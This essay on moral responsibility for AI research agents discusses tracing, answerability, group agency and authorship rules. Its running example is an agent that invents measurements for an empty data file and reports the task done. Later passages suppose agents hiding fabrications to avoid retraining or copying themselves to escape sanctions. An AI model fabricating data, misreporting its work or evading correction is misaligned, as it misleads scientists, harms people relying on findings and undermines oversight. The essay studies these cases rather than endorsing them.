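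It can also be hard to say where tracing should stop. If the scientist skipped the logs without knowing that they mattered, we have to ask whether that ignorance was culpable too, and so on. Volitionists, who would excuse John for throwing away the booklet unless he knew he was doing wrong, keep tracing back until they find an act the person knew was wrong. A scientist who never thought about the logs may not have committed one. Those who think carelessness is enough for blame can stop at the first point where the scientist fell short of a reasonable standard.

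The second limit is that the later outcome must have been foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. Suppose a laboratory decided in 2019 to save money by not keeping records of its software runs, and in 2026 nobody notices that an agent made up its data because those records are missing. The decision was a fault even in 2019, and it contributed to the false finding. But whoever made it could not have expected research agents, so it would be odd to blame them for what an agent did.

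Some people may feel that this blame is derivative, and that a responsibility gap remains for the machine's own conduct. Himmelreich answers that the objection has little to do with machines, because on a tracing theory all responsibility is derivative.

### A small lapse and a large harm

Even when a case meets both conditions, the blame can seem too large for the fault. Failing to open a file is a small lapse. Suppose the false finding concerns a drug, and other researchers rely on it to run a trial in which patients are hurt. Blaming the scientist for those injuries seems harsh, especially if a colleague never opens files either but has been lucky with the database and so has not contributed to any harm.

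Some philosophers accept this as moral luck, meaning that an outcome can affect how much blame someone deserves even when they could not control it. Most of us blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. Others think both drivers are equally to blame and that we are merely more upset about the first.

Michael Zimmerman offers a useful middle position, which separates how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. The unlucky scientist is to blame for not checking, for the false finding and perhaps for the injuries, while the lucky colleague is to blame only for not checking. On his view, neither is a worse person or deserves harsher treatment, because the severity of blame should depend on the lapse rather than the harm.

 

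This removes the mismatch but leaves Danaher's retribution gap, since people who have suffered great harm may find the resulting blame far too mild. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that all users of self-driving cars should pay for accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all take the same risk and only luck determines who has an accident. He doubts that this would satisfy people who want to see someone punished.

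Failing to open a file can be a serious lapse. Himmelreich suggests that we expect people to know more when more is at stake. A scientist whose paper may affect how doctors treat patients therefore has more reason to check the data, and is more at fault if they don't.

### Three supervising scientists

Suppose that in late 2026 three scientists, Dora, Emil and Farah, each give a research agent the empty file and receive the same paper. Dora submits it unread. Emil reads it closely before submitting it. Farah spends a day auditing the logs and code but misses the fabrication and submits it too.

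Dora is the easiest to blame. She put her name to claims she had not read, which was wrong whatever the paper contained. Reading it would not have exposed the invented effect, which looked unremarkable, but she didn't know that, and she also skipped the checks that would have exposed it. Even if the agent failed in a new way, that would excuse only people who had guarded against the known failures, and Dora would have published whatever the agent produced. If she had also read the warnings about invented data, she was reckless.

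Emil took some care, so he was not indifferent. He may say he treated the agent like a trusted postdoc, whose raw data he would not normally open. But he trusts a postdoc partly because the postdoc understands why fabrication is wrong and could lose a career over it. He has neither assurance with an agent, and even an honest report from it is little evidence that the next will be honest. Most of the evidence is also missing from a manuscript, as the audit experiments showed.

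By late 2026, Emil can't easily claim that he had never heard of invented data, though a volitionist would still excuse him if it never occurred to him that he ought to look further. The more common view is that he is somewhat to blame, because opening the file would have taken seconds.

Farah's log records that the agent loaded 2,400 rows. She confirms that the numbers in the paper match the agent's files and that the analysis code is correct. But she overlooks the script that generated the rows, which is named like a data-cleaning step, and never opens the original export. She may deserve mild criticism for missing the one check that mattered, but that check looks more obvious in hindsight than it did among the dozens she could have made.

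For a case with no lapse at all, the story has to change. Suppose the file does contain 2,400 rows, but the export dropped 50 readings from one column. The agent fills the blanks with plausible values, enough to make a doubtful effect look significant, and does not disclose this. Farah opens the file, counts the rows and compares 20 of them, chosen at random, with the data the agent used. The chance that her sample contains none of the 50 altered rows is roughly

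(2,350 / 2,400)²⁰ ≈ 0.66.

She would need to compare about 140 rows to have a 95% chance of catching one. If 20 is already more than careful colleagues would check, it is hard to say what she did wrong. (A program could compare every cell in a moment, so once scientists routinely use one, this excuse will weaken too.)

Farah's innocence does not clear anyone else. A builder who told the agent never to stop and gave it no way to report missing values may still be culpable. But suppose that the builder and developer had tested for invented data, fixed what they found and warned customers about the remaining risk, and that the institution had trained its staff. We would then trace the failure back to several reasonable decisions and find no one at fault.

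Farah must still explain how the paper came about, correct or retract it, and warn people who relied on it. If she refuses, she becomes culpable for refusing.

### Answering without being at fault

Farah resembles the lorry driver in a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that he is responsible for the death even though he is not to blame. In Kiener's view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability, because it requires no fault. The driver must answer for the death even if he took care, but he can give a good answer by showing that he did. Under strict liability in law, showing this would make no difference.

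Kiener builds his argument on Gardner's idea about reasons. If you fail to take your children to the beach as you should have, your reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He fulfilled it but hit a child anyway. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would insult the child's parents. The next best thing is to acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously.

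Under this standard, many people can have to answer for harm involving AI. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for clear conditions. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip to save fuel. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Both people must answer for the whole crash, since it can't be divided into Carol's part and Dan's part. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but doesn't remove it. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash, but was never used, doesn't have to answer for it.

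In the empty-file story, the developer, builder, institution and scientist all contributed and had some duty to prevent false findings. Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Making everyone answer is impractical, and picking out a few is unfair. One solution he considers is for somebody to volunteer, which lets others hold that person answerable without injustice.

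A defender of the gap can accept nearly all of this. Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher worried that nobody deserves blame, which can be true even when many people owe explanations. Kiener replies that if there is a fair system for giving answers, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. This is persuasive for Farah, but less so for someone who lost a year because of her paper and wants more than an explanation, though perhaps nobody owes them more.

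In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that the technology creates no responsibility gap, so he rejects both the pessimists who would halt the technology and the optimists who try to bridge the gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to include new kinds of machine. The way science handles honest errors offers some support for this view. When an honest paper turns out to be wrong, colleagues ask questions, the authors explain and the journal corrects the record, often without anyone being accused. These practices would handle Farah's paper quite well.

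Whether this settles the matter depends on which comes first, being responsible or holding people responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think this dispute underlies much of the debate and often goes unstated. If our practices of holding people responsible come first, changing them can change who is responsible. If being responsible comes first, a practice can run smoothly and still blame the wrong person. Scapegoating is also a way of coping with harm, so Tigard's view needs some way to tell a fair adaptation from an unfair one.

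### Whether the remaining gap matters

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who defend the idea of responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur, though he does not deny that they exist. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict or control what it did, but she is obviously to blame. A machine's autonomy therefore doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. It could excuse only people who were careful, so Königs asks what careful conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

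The altered version of Farah's case suggests an answer, though it concerns the builder more than Farah. If an ordinary statistics package silently filled blanks with invented readings, we could blame the programmer who wrote it to do so. Nobody wrote that step for the agent, so its autonomy leaves no programmer to blame, though it does not change whether Farah acted well.

Königs also doubts that such gaps do any harm. He argues that people would still have an incentive to take care, contrary to the usual fear, because they can be blamed, made to pay or punished if they are careless. Nor is he persuaded by Sparrow's claim that we owe it to the dead to have someone responsible. He says we can show respect in other ways, and the best is to avoid killing people in the first place. Readers of research would presumably also rather have fewer false papers than more people to blame for them.

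A weakness of the incentive argument is that fear of blame encourages people to supervise each study carefully, but gives careful people no reason to run fewer studies. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 carefully supervised studies contains invented data that nobody could reasonably have caught. A field that publishes 10,000 such studies a year gets about two false papers. If agents raise that to 500,000 studies, it gets about 100, and nobody is at fault for any of them. Königs could reply that this calls for better agents or a tax, not for blame. That may be right, but it means that the responsibility gap involves a harm that blame alone cannot control.

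Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. Many moral choices are tragic, in that serious considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the burden. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare a person that burden. The sepsis program that Srinivasan and colleagues asked their agents to build involved such a choice, because no program could meet both the safety target and the budget.

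In the same example, though, the teams of agents often gave up safety to save money without noticing. A hospital that used such a program might never learn that anyone had made a tragic choice, let alone have the chance to object. Whoever decides to hand over the choice must also answer for that decision. Danaher's argument doesn't help the supervising scientist either, because the agent faced no moral dilemma. It could have reported that the file was empty instead of inventing measurements.

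### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the whole debate is misdirected, because blame is never both appropriate and impossible when a machine causes harm. Either nobody did wrong, so no blame is missing, or somebody did, and we can blame a designer, manufacturer or regulator indirectly. On this view, Farah's altered case is an accident.

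Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They are more concerned about whether the machine was safe enough to use. A machine has a "control gap" if its actual control over events falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate, which would involve responding to reasons. The agent in the empty-file story could produce thousands of measurements, but did not treat the lack of data as a reason to stop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control" in response to such gaps.

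This is useful in practice because people can measure and reduce a control gap before anyone is hurt. Builders can, for example, test whether their agents stop when data are missing and compare the results. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and if the agent exceeds that level, we will want to know who released it and why. The question of blame then concerns an earlier stage, where it is easier to hold the developer and builder responsible than it was in Matthias's argument.

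The charge of incoherence is also hasty. Blame cannot be fitting if nobody meets the conditions for it, but people who complain of a gap may mean that somebody should have been in a position to meet them. When nine agents split up a job and none has to trace the data to its source, or when a laboratory uses an agent without deciding who will check its inputs, the complaint is that nobody was assigned a task that somebody should have been assigned. That complaint makes sense even if everyone did their assigned tasks well.

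## Whether the research agent or its company can be responsible

In the altered version of Farah's story, every person took reasonable care and a false finding still appeared. The research agent that made up the missing values and the company that built it could still be to blame. We have so far left open whether a company can be a moral agent, but have assumed that the research agent is not one. Some philosophers would dispute that assumption.

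### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made the best-known case for counting software as a moral agent in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their definition, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules it follows in doing so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The definition doesn't require beliefs, feelings or free will.

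A research agent arguably qualifies as a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. It reads files, takes the next step without waiting for anyone, and changes its approach as results come in, and any measurements it invents can hurt people who rely on them. But by "accountability" Floridi and Sanders mean being a source of good or evil, not having a duty to explain oneself, and they distinguish it from responsibility in the sense that involves praise and blame. We may therefore evaluate and correct their mindless moral agents, but we have no grounds to blame them, so this view does not fill the gap that Matthias described.

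*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer on things for practical reasons. On this view, a society can confer these separately, so it could hold an AI system culpable without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This works well for liability, since a community can decide who pays, but it is less convincing for culpability. If it is fair to blame an agent only when it deserves blame, a society cannot make the blame fair just by adopting a useful convention.

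### Whether sampling is choosing

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, take the stricter view. Someone can cause damage without being morally responsible for it, as when a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. They argue that a moral agent must understand its duties and have an internal motivation to fulfil them. They see too little evidence of either in today's research agents, which lack a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They accept that this is controversial and that future systems might qualify, but that possibility does not make today's agents responsible, just as an eight-year-old cannot vote yet even though they will probably grow up.

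Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers a more detailed argument about language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models do not have such thoughts and cannot regard their actions as their own.
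5. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken.

The title refers to how a language model produces text. It gives every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) a score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of word *i* is

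exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*),

where the sum covers all the possible words and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the builder can change. The program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose an agent with an empty file can continue with either "quit", which scores 0, or "generate", which scores 2. At a temperature of 1, it quits about 12% of the time. At 0.5 it quits about 2% of the time, and at 2 about 27%. The builder can make the agent stop more often by turning a dial, although the model itself has not changed at all.

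This supports Keshet's claim that randomness is not choice. But a builder can remove the randomness by always taking the word with the highest score, and Keshet would still deny that the model chooses. The argument therefore rests on the fourth premise, which has weaker support. Keshet describes models as learning to predict human text, with sampling only after training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This does not show that anything matters to the model, but it does mean that "statistical patterns in text" no longer fully describes what the model has learned. Even a complete low-level description would not rule out reasons at a higher level, since one could also describe a person's brain as cells that fire when their inputs reach a threshold.

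Keshet also says that models do not respond to reasons, which researchers can partly test. The models that Meguimtsop and Acuna tested could usually recognise misconduct when asked, but this often didn't change what they did. A reminder of research ethics made them refuse more often. The models therefore seem to respond to reasons inconsistently rather than not at all. People also do things they know are wrong, but we can usually hold them to what they said yesterday. If an agent reports one run honestly and fabricates results in the next, we have little reason to think it has any lasting commitment. Today's research agents are therefore probably not culpable, but the way they pick words is not a good reason to think so.

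### What a sanction could do

A scientist who fabricates data can lose a job, a grant and the trust of colleagues. A research agent has no career to lose, and the run that fabricated the data ended when the agent reported that the task was done. The same model may be running thousands of other studies, and its developer may replace it next month, so it isn't clear what we would be punishing.

Floridi and Sanders suggested that people could monitor and modify a harmful artificial agent, disconnect it or delete it. Leibo and colleagues list four purposes for sanctions on AI systems: deterring others, satisfying people's wish for retribution, removing a faulty system, and reforming it. Removal and reform would help, but neither requires the system to be a moral agent. Resnik and colleagues compare an agent to a faulty fuel pump, which a mechanic repairs or replaces without blaming it.

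Leibo and colleagues count corrective training as a sanction, but in one respect it is a repair, because the case for it depends on what the model is likely to do next. If testing shows that a model would invent data for an empty file, the developer has just as much reason to retrain it as if it had already done so in a published study. Punishing a scientist for a fabrication they have not committed, by contrast, would be unjust. This difference remains even if retraining changes a model's behaviour far more reliably than a reprimand changes a scientist's.

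Deterrence is harder because it works only on something that can foresee the sanction and has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI systems property rights, partly so that fines would matter to them. But an agent that exists for one analysis has little use for property, and one that did act to avoid retraining might find it easier to hide invented data than to stop inventing it. The same is true of people, but their colleagues know them and may notice. A sanctioned agent could also copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may close it and open another under a new name.

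Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a unique identifier, so that others can see whether it is linked to particular errors. They concede that after enough updates it is hard to say whether an agent is still the same system. If the identifiers worked, an agent would acquire a sort of reputation, but the reputation would matter to potential buyers and hence to the company selling the agent. Withdrawing an agent likewise affects the company, which loses revenue, while the agent loses nothing it can care about. Someone who wasted a year on an agent's false finding may get some satisfaction from its withdrawal, though perhaps not much if the company was about to retire the model anyway.

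### Suing the ship

A legal system can sanction something without blaming it. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. Leibo and colleagues explain that this is useful because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. They propose similar treatment for AI systems with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

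Most research agents are not like that, because the developer, the builder, the institution and the scientist are all fairly easy to find. Making the agent a legal person would add a fifth party and could protect the other four from liability. Leibo and colleagues mention the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with, which capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. They suggest that owners of AI systems might likewise have to set aside capital or buy insurance. Suppose a builder deposits $1 million for an agent, and the agent's invented data cause $10 million of damage in a drug trial. If the law caps liability at the deposit, the victims are $9 million short. Without the cap, the deposit is a useful guarantee, but it does not require the agent to be a legal person.

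Resnik and his co-authors expect that companies selling agents will want to shift liability onto the agents. They also point out that giving an agent legal status would not make it a moral agent. American law has recognised rights of corporations for more than 130 years, yet a corporation still cannot be the inventor on a patent.

### The company as a group agent

A company has assets and a reputation, and it usually outlasts any one of its products. Whether it can also be culpable depends on whether it makes its own decisions. Pettit's voting example suggested that it might, because a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a morally significant choice, have the ability and the evidence to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between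 them.

Consciousness is not among these conditions, so we can apply them to a research agent too. The entries on the agent's judgement and control rely on Meguimtsop and Acuna's tests.

| Condition | System builder | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| A morally significant choice | Whether to release an agent with orders never to stop | Whether to invent measurements or report that the file is empty |
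| Judgement | Staff can test the agent, discuss the results and record a conclusion | Can usually recognise misconduct when someone asks |
| Control | Managers can delay the release or change the instructions | Often carries out requests that it would classify as misconduct |

Suppose one team at the builder knows that customers' data exports often fail, and another knows that the agent invents data when a file is empty. Neither knows what the other knows, and each acts reasonably given what it does know. No employee has enough information to foresee the false finding, but the company does, and it could have arranged for the teams to talk. It makes sense to blame the company even if no employee deserves blame. In Farah's altered case, by contrast, the builder had tested its agent, fixed the problems it found and warned its customers, so blaming the company would be no fairer than blaming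 its staff.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems to companies, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people. He tentatively argues that an AI system could become a responsible moral agent under the right conditions. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has arranged to take over the liability. Going by the table, research agents still fall short on control, so for now someone else would have to accept liability.

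Comparing research agents with companies creates a difficulty for those who think moral agency requires a body, consciousness or guilt, because a company has none of these either. They can reply that a company's members have all three. Those members consider whether releasing an agent is wrong, and some of them may worry about it. This seems a good reason to treat companies and agents differently, although it also makes the company's responsibility depend heavily on its members.

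The usual objection is that blaming a company excuses its members, a worry Thompson raised about government. If everyone blames the company that built the agent, an engineer who saw the agent invent data and told nobody may never have to explain that silence. List and Pettit intend the group's responsibility to add to that of its members, and blaming the company does not reduce the blame its members deserve. The engineer can be culpable for staying silent, a manager for discouraging bad news, and the company for having no procedure that would have revealed the problem.

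The objection is stronger when applied to penalties. A fine reduces the value of shares, including those of people who bought them after the misconduct. Investigators who have obtained a large settlement may also stop looking for the engineer.

### Whose name goes on the paper

Scientists as well as philosophers have to address these questions, because someone's name has to go on each paper. Names have long identified who should answer for a text. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* quotes the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that texts began to have real authors when authors could be punished for them.

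The dispute over AI authorship began in the winter of 2022–2023, when some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. According to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed substantially, while the editor Holden Thorp wanted to keep AI out of manuscripts altogether. Most journals came to allow AI tools but not AI authors. The *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* gives the usual reason, which is that authors must be morally responsible and only persons can be. It admits that this may look like settling the question by stipulation.

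Robert Pennock, writing in American Scientist (2024), compares signing a paper to endorsing a cheque. The author may not have written every sentence, but has checked the data and calculations and vouches that the evidence is good. An agent can write the sentences, but its name on the paper doesn't guarantee the evidence.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers but denies that scientific authors have to. He says we could drop the requirement, keep it and substantially revise current practice, or hold authors responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. His point is somewhat persuasive for large collaborations, where a statistician may be unable to vouch for the laboratory work. The Ethics Blog, discussing Levy's exchange with Gert Helgesson and William Bülow, takes the middle position that authors answer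 for the part they can judge but must also raise any suspicions about the rest. A research agent would struggle to meet even this reduced duty, because it cannot answer for its own part in Levy's sense.

If Levy is right, we could separate credit from responsibility and list the agent for its contribution while a human answers for the paper. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, reports that Brian Earp and colleagues have also argued for splitting authorship into parts. Pennock would use something like film credits, which list who did what and mention the equipment separately.

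Whether a research agent or its company can be responsible has become an urgent question in mathematics. In August 2026, a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. A paper can name its human authors, the company that ran the model, or the model itself, and the choice matters when a result turns out to be false.

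**Only humans sign.** The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), whose signatories page lists 4,443 names, gives credit to humans and makes human authors exclusively responsible for correct results and complete citations. Under this rule, if the paper based on the empty file proves false, readers know whom to ask. But the author may have done very little of the work. Resnik and colleagues reply that such people should do more, for example by auditing the data, and a proper audit would have exposed the empty file. It can also be hard to decide which human to name. One reader of Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, proposed the person who wrote the prompt, but another pointed out that an AI had written the prompt.

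OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the company's Sébastien Bubeck defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed and it would be wrong to single out those at the end of the process. This is the problem of many hands applied to credit. If a result proved false, the same reasoning would make it hard to find anyone inside the company who had to explain it. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many computer science journals, requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not permit collective authorship.

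In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that naming humans as authors would misrepresent proofs that an AI system generated, but that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. This promise is easier to keep in mathematics than elsewhere, because the model also wrote each proof in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, whereas no similar program can confirm that a laboratory took its measurements.

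The complaints that followed were about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the mathematician Stephen Miller accused OpenAI of presenting an argument from his 2016 paper as its own. A spokesperson promised small updates to the paper and repeated that the company took responsibility for correctness, but that does not answer the accusation of plagiarism. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October, mathematicians outside the company set up a public project to fix incomplete citations and unclear proofs in OpenAI's newer results.

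After Anthropic announced its own disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a reader of Computational Complexity remarked that "Claude", the company's model, was now an author. Naming the model may accurately describe where a proof came from, but if the result is false, Claude cannot decide to retract it or bear any penalty, so readers still have to turn to the company. Claude may also be unable to settle where an idea came from. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) describes a scientist in Copenhagen who disputed Anthropic's account of a discovery, saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. Investigating such a complaint requires the company's records of what the model received, because the model's own account of its sources would not be enough.

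Four physicists tried a compromise in a February 2026 paper. They listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?* This gives readers a person to contact about the model's part, but it helps them only if he has agreed to answer their questions and can see enough of the model's work to do so.

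## Closing the gap by assigning responsibility in advance

When Kevin Weil signed a physics paper on behalf of OpenAI, readers had someone to ask about the role of the company's model. A laboratory could deliberately arrange this by deciding, before a study begins, who will answer for its research agent. Whether that closes a responsibility gap depends on what the person takes on, which might be blame, a duty to explain, or only a duty to pay.

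### What a role adds

Gita and Hugo worked in the laboratory with the empty data file, and neither opened the file before the paper went out. The laboratory had asked Gita, but not Hugo, to check all raw data that month. They behaved identically, but only Gita did wrong, because only she had a duty to look.

Hart's example of role responsibility was a ship's captain who gets drunk every night and loses the ship. The captain has failed the passengers and crew, whereas a passenger who drinks just as much has failed nobody. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) applies Hart's senses of responsibility to AI and gives the example of a safety engineer, whose role includes understanding what caused an event.

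A role mainly affects two of the five conditions of culpability, wrongdoing and knowledge. It turns an omission into a breach of duty and raises the standard for what its holder should have known, so Gita can't excuse herself by saying that it never occurred to her to open the file. But a role does not give its holder control. If the laboratory gives Gita the duty but no access to the file, the fault lies with whoever assigned her the duty. A role therefore makes its holder accountable at once, but culpable only if they neglect it.

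### Accepting responsibility beforehand

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that a fully autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity for which nobody deserves blame. But they think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high military or political rank agrees beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. That person needs no other causal link to the atrocity. They compare this agreed responsibility to the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people agree on it.

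They admit that blaming someone without a causal link usually amounts to scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. The officer enjoys the prestige of high office, and in exchange gives up some freedom to a future that a machine will partly decide. (Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons. They claim only that if an army uses them, somebody can accept responsibility for the results.)

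The proposal has an officer accept blame and punishment, so it is meant to make the officer culpable. Kiener objects that signing a form cannot do this, because blame is fitting only when someone is at fault. A careful officer does not come to be at fault by signing, any more than people become hateful by declaring that others should hate them, and a careless officer would be at fault without signing.

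Having an officer accept responsibility in advance might make the officer legally liable, since the law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener doubts that this suits war crimes, because offences that need no proof of fault are mostly minor and carry little stigma. The officer also signs only once, before anyone can foresee the harm. Letting officers decide case by case whether to accept responsibility would give them more control, but if they all refused, the responsibility gap would remain.

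These objections are much weaker against a promise to pay. A builder can agree, as an insurer might, to compensate anyone harmed by its agent's invented data. The promise makes the builder liable even if it was not at fault.

Kiener (2025) proposes instead that people take on a duty to explain. Kiener describes taking responsibility as a possible "normative power", an ability to change what people owe one another by saying so. Consent works this way. If you tell a neighbour they can borrow your ladder, taking it is no longer theft. Similarly, a scientist who says "I will answer for this agent's work" acquires a duty to explain it that they might not otherwise have had.

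Volunteering to take responsibility makes a person accountable, but not culpable or obliged to pay. Unlike the officer's agreement, a person can also do this after the harm, so a laboratory that forgot to appoint anyone can still find a volunteer. Kiener accepts that the effect may be limited. A volunteer with no access to the agent's logs may be unable to give the explanation they promised.

People are also least likely to volunteer to take responsibility where others most need them to. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for harm done by the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for it, because their work morally entangles them with what those systems do. We treat parents similarly. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, even a careful parent normally apologises and offers to pay, and a parent who did neither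 would seem to have misunderstood what being a parent involves.

Moral entanglement produces accountability and perhaps some duty to make amends, but not culpability for the original harm. It improves on volunteering because it applies to the builder and the developer whether or not they step forward. But it is hard to say what it requires of each person in a company of several hundred, most of whom have never heard of the laboratory.

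### Guarantors in science

Scientific journals have also assigned responsibility in advance. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued that authorship no longer worked in medicine because papers had more authors, each more specialised, and readers could not tell who deserved credit or who should answer for mistakes. They proposed that papers instead list contributors and describe what each did, with certain contributors acting as guarantors for the integrity of the whole paper.

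A guarantor could prevent the fragmentation that Braham and van Hees described, by making sure that Ben analysed the data Anna approved.

Journals kept the word "author" but adopted part of the idea. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, requires authors to meet four criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the study's design or to its data.
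2. They drafted the paper or revised it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The fourth criterion, which the committee added in 2013, requires authors only to agree to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of the work. An author who did not cause an error, and could not have spotted it, can still keep that promise. Authors become accountable by agreeing to the criterion, but their culpability still depends on what each of them did and knew.

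Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, extend the idea to research agents. Because team members will differ in how well they can use agents and check the results, the team could appoint an "AI guarantor", or an AI-validation expert, who takes responsibility for the integrity of the AI's contributions. Hosseini and colleagues also want institutions to train researchers to verify AI output.

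Such a role would have helped Farah, who audited the logs and code but never opened the original export. If the guarantor's written duties had included comparing the agent's data with the original export, she would have known beforehand that this check mattered, and skipping it would have been a clear failure rather than a forgivable oversight. But the list of duties has to come from experience, so it will be of little use against an error nobody has seen before.

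It is also unclear what kind of expert the guarantor should be. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that laboratories rarely write down much of what they know. An experienced researcher may sense that a result looks too clean without being able to say exactly why. An AI specialist who had never worked with the laboratory's instruments could trace every number without noticing that the result looked too clean.

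### Three duties for human authors

In October 2026, Resnik and colleagues published a fuller account of human authors' duties when an agent does the research. They hold that because an agent lacks the moral agency an author needs, the humans must oversee the agent, disclose what it did, and be accountable for the research after publication.

Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists should stay involved throughout the study and treat the agent like a graduate student or postdoc who will make some mistakes and need criticism. They reply to the objection that so much supervision defeats the purpose of a machine that can work alone by saying that speed should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability. They can still imagine routine work such as carbon dating becoming highly automated.

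The comparison with a postdoc is meant as a reason to look closely, but it could backfire. Emil used it to justify not opening the raw data.

Disclosure means stating the agent's name and version and what it contributed, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. This could go in the methods section, in language readers can follow. IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* describes a similar proposal by Robert Braun, called CRediT-AI, in which authors specify where AI shaped their contributions and remain responsible for the claims.

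Disclosure would not have exposed the empty file, because the scientist would have written in good faith that the agent had analysed the laboratory's measurements. Disclosure would help later if another laboratory caught the same version of the agent inventing data, because readers could then look up the other papers that had relied on that version.

Accountability after publication includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting or retracting the paper, and responding to allegations of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues add that if an agent fabricates data or plagiarises text, the human scientist should be held morally responsible and may also face legal liability.

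Resnik and colleagues recognise that some researchers will find it "drastic and punitive" to hold principal investigators fully responsible for an agent's misdeeds, since they do not usually bear full responsibility for those of their students and staff. Resnik and colleagues say they sympathise, but they call the alternative, in which nobody is responsible, "morally indefensible".

### From an indefensible gap to a responsible scientist

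Their argument seems to run as follows:

1. It would be indefensible if nobody were responsible when an agent commits research misconduct.
2. Therefore, somebody is responsible.
3. The agent is not responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore, the scientist who used it is responsible.

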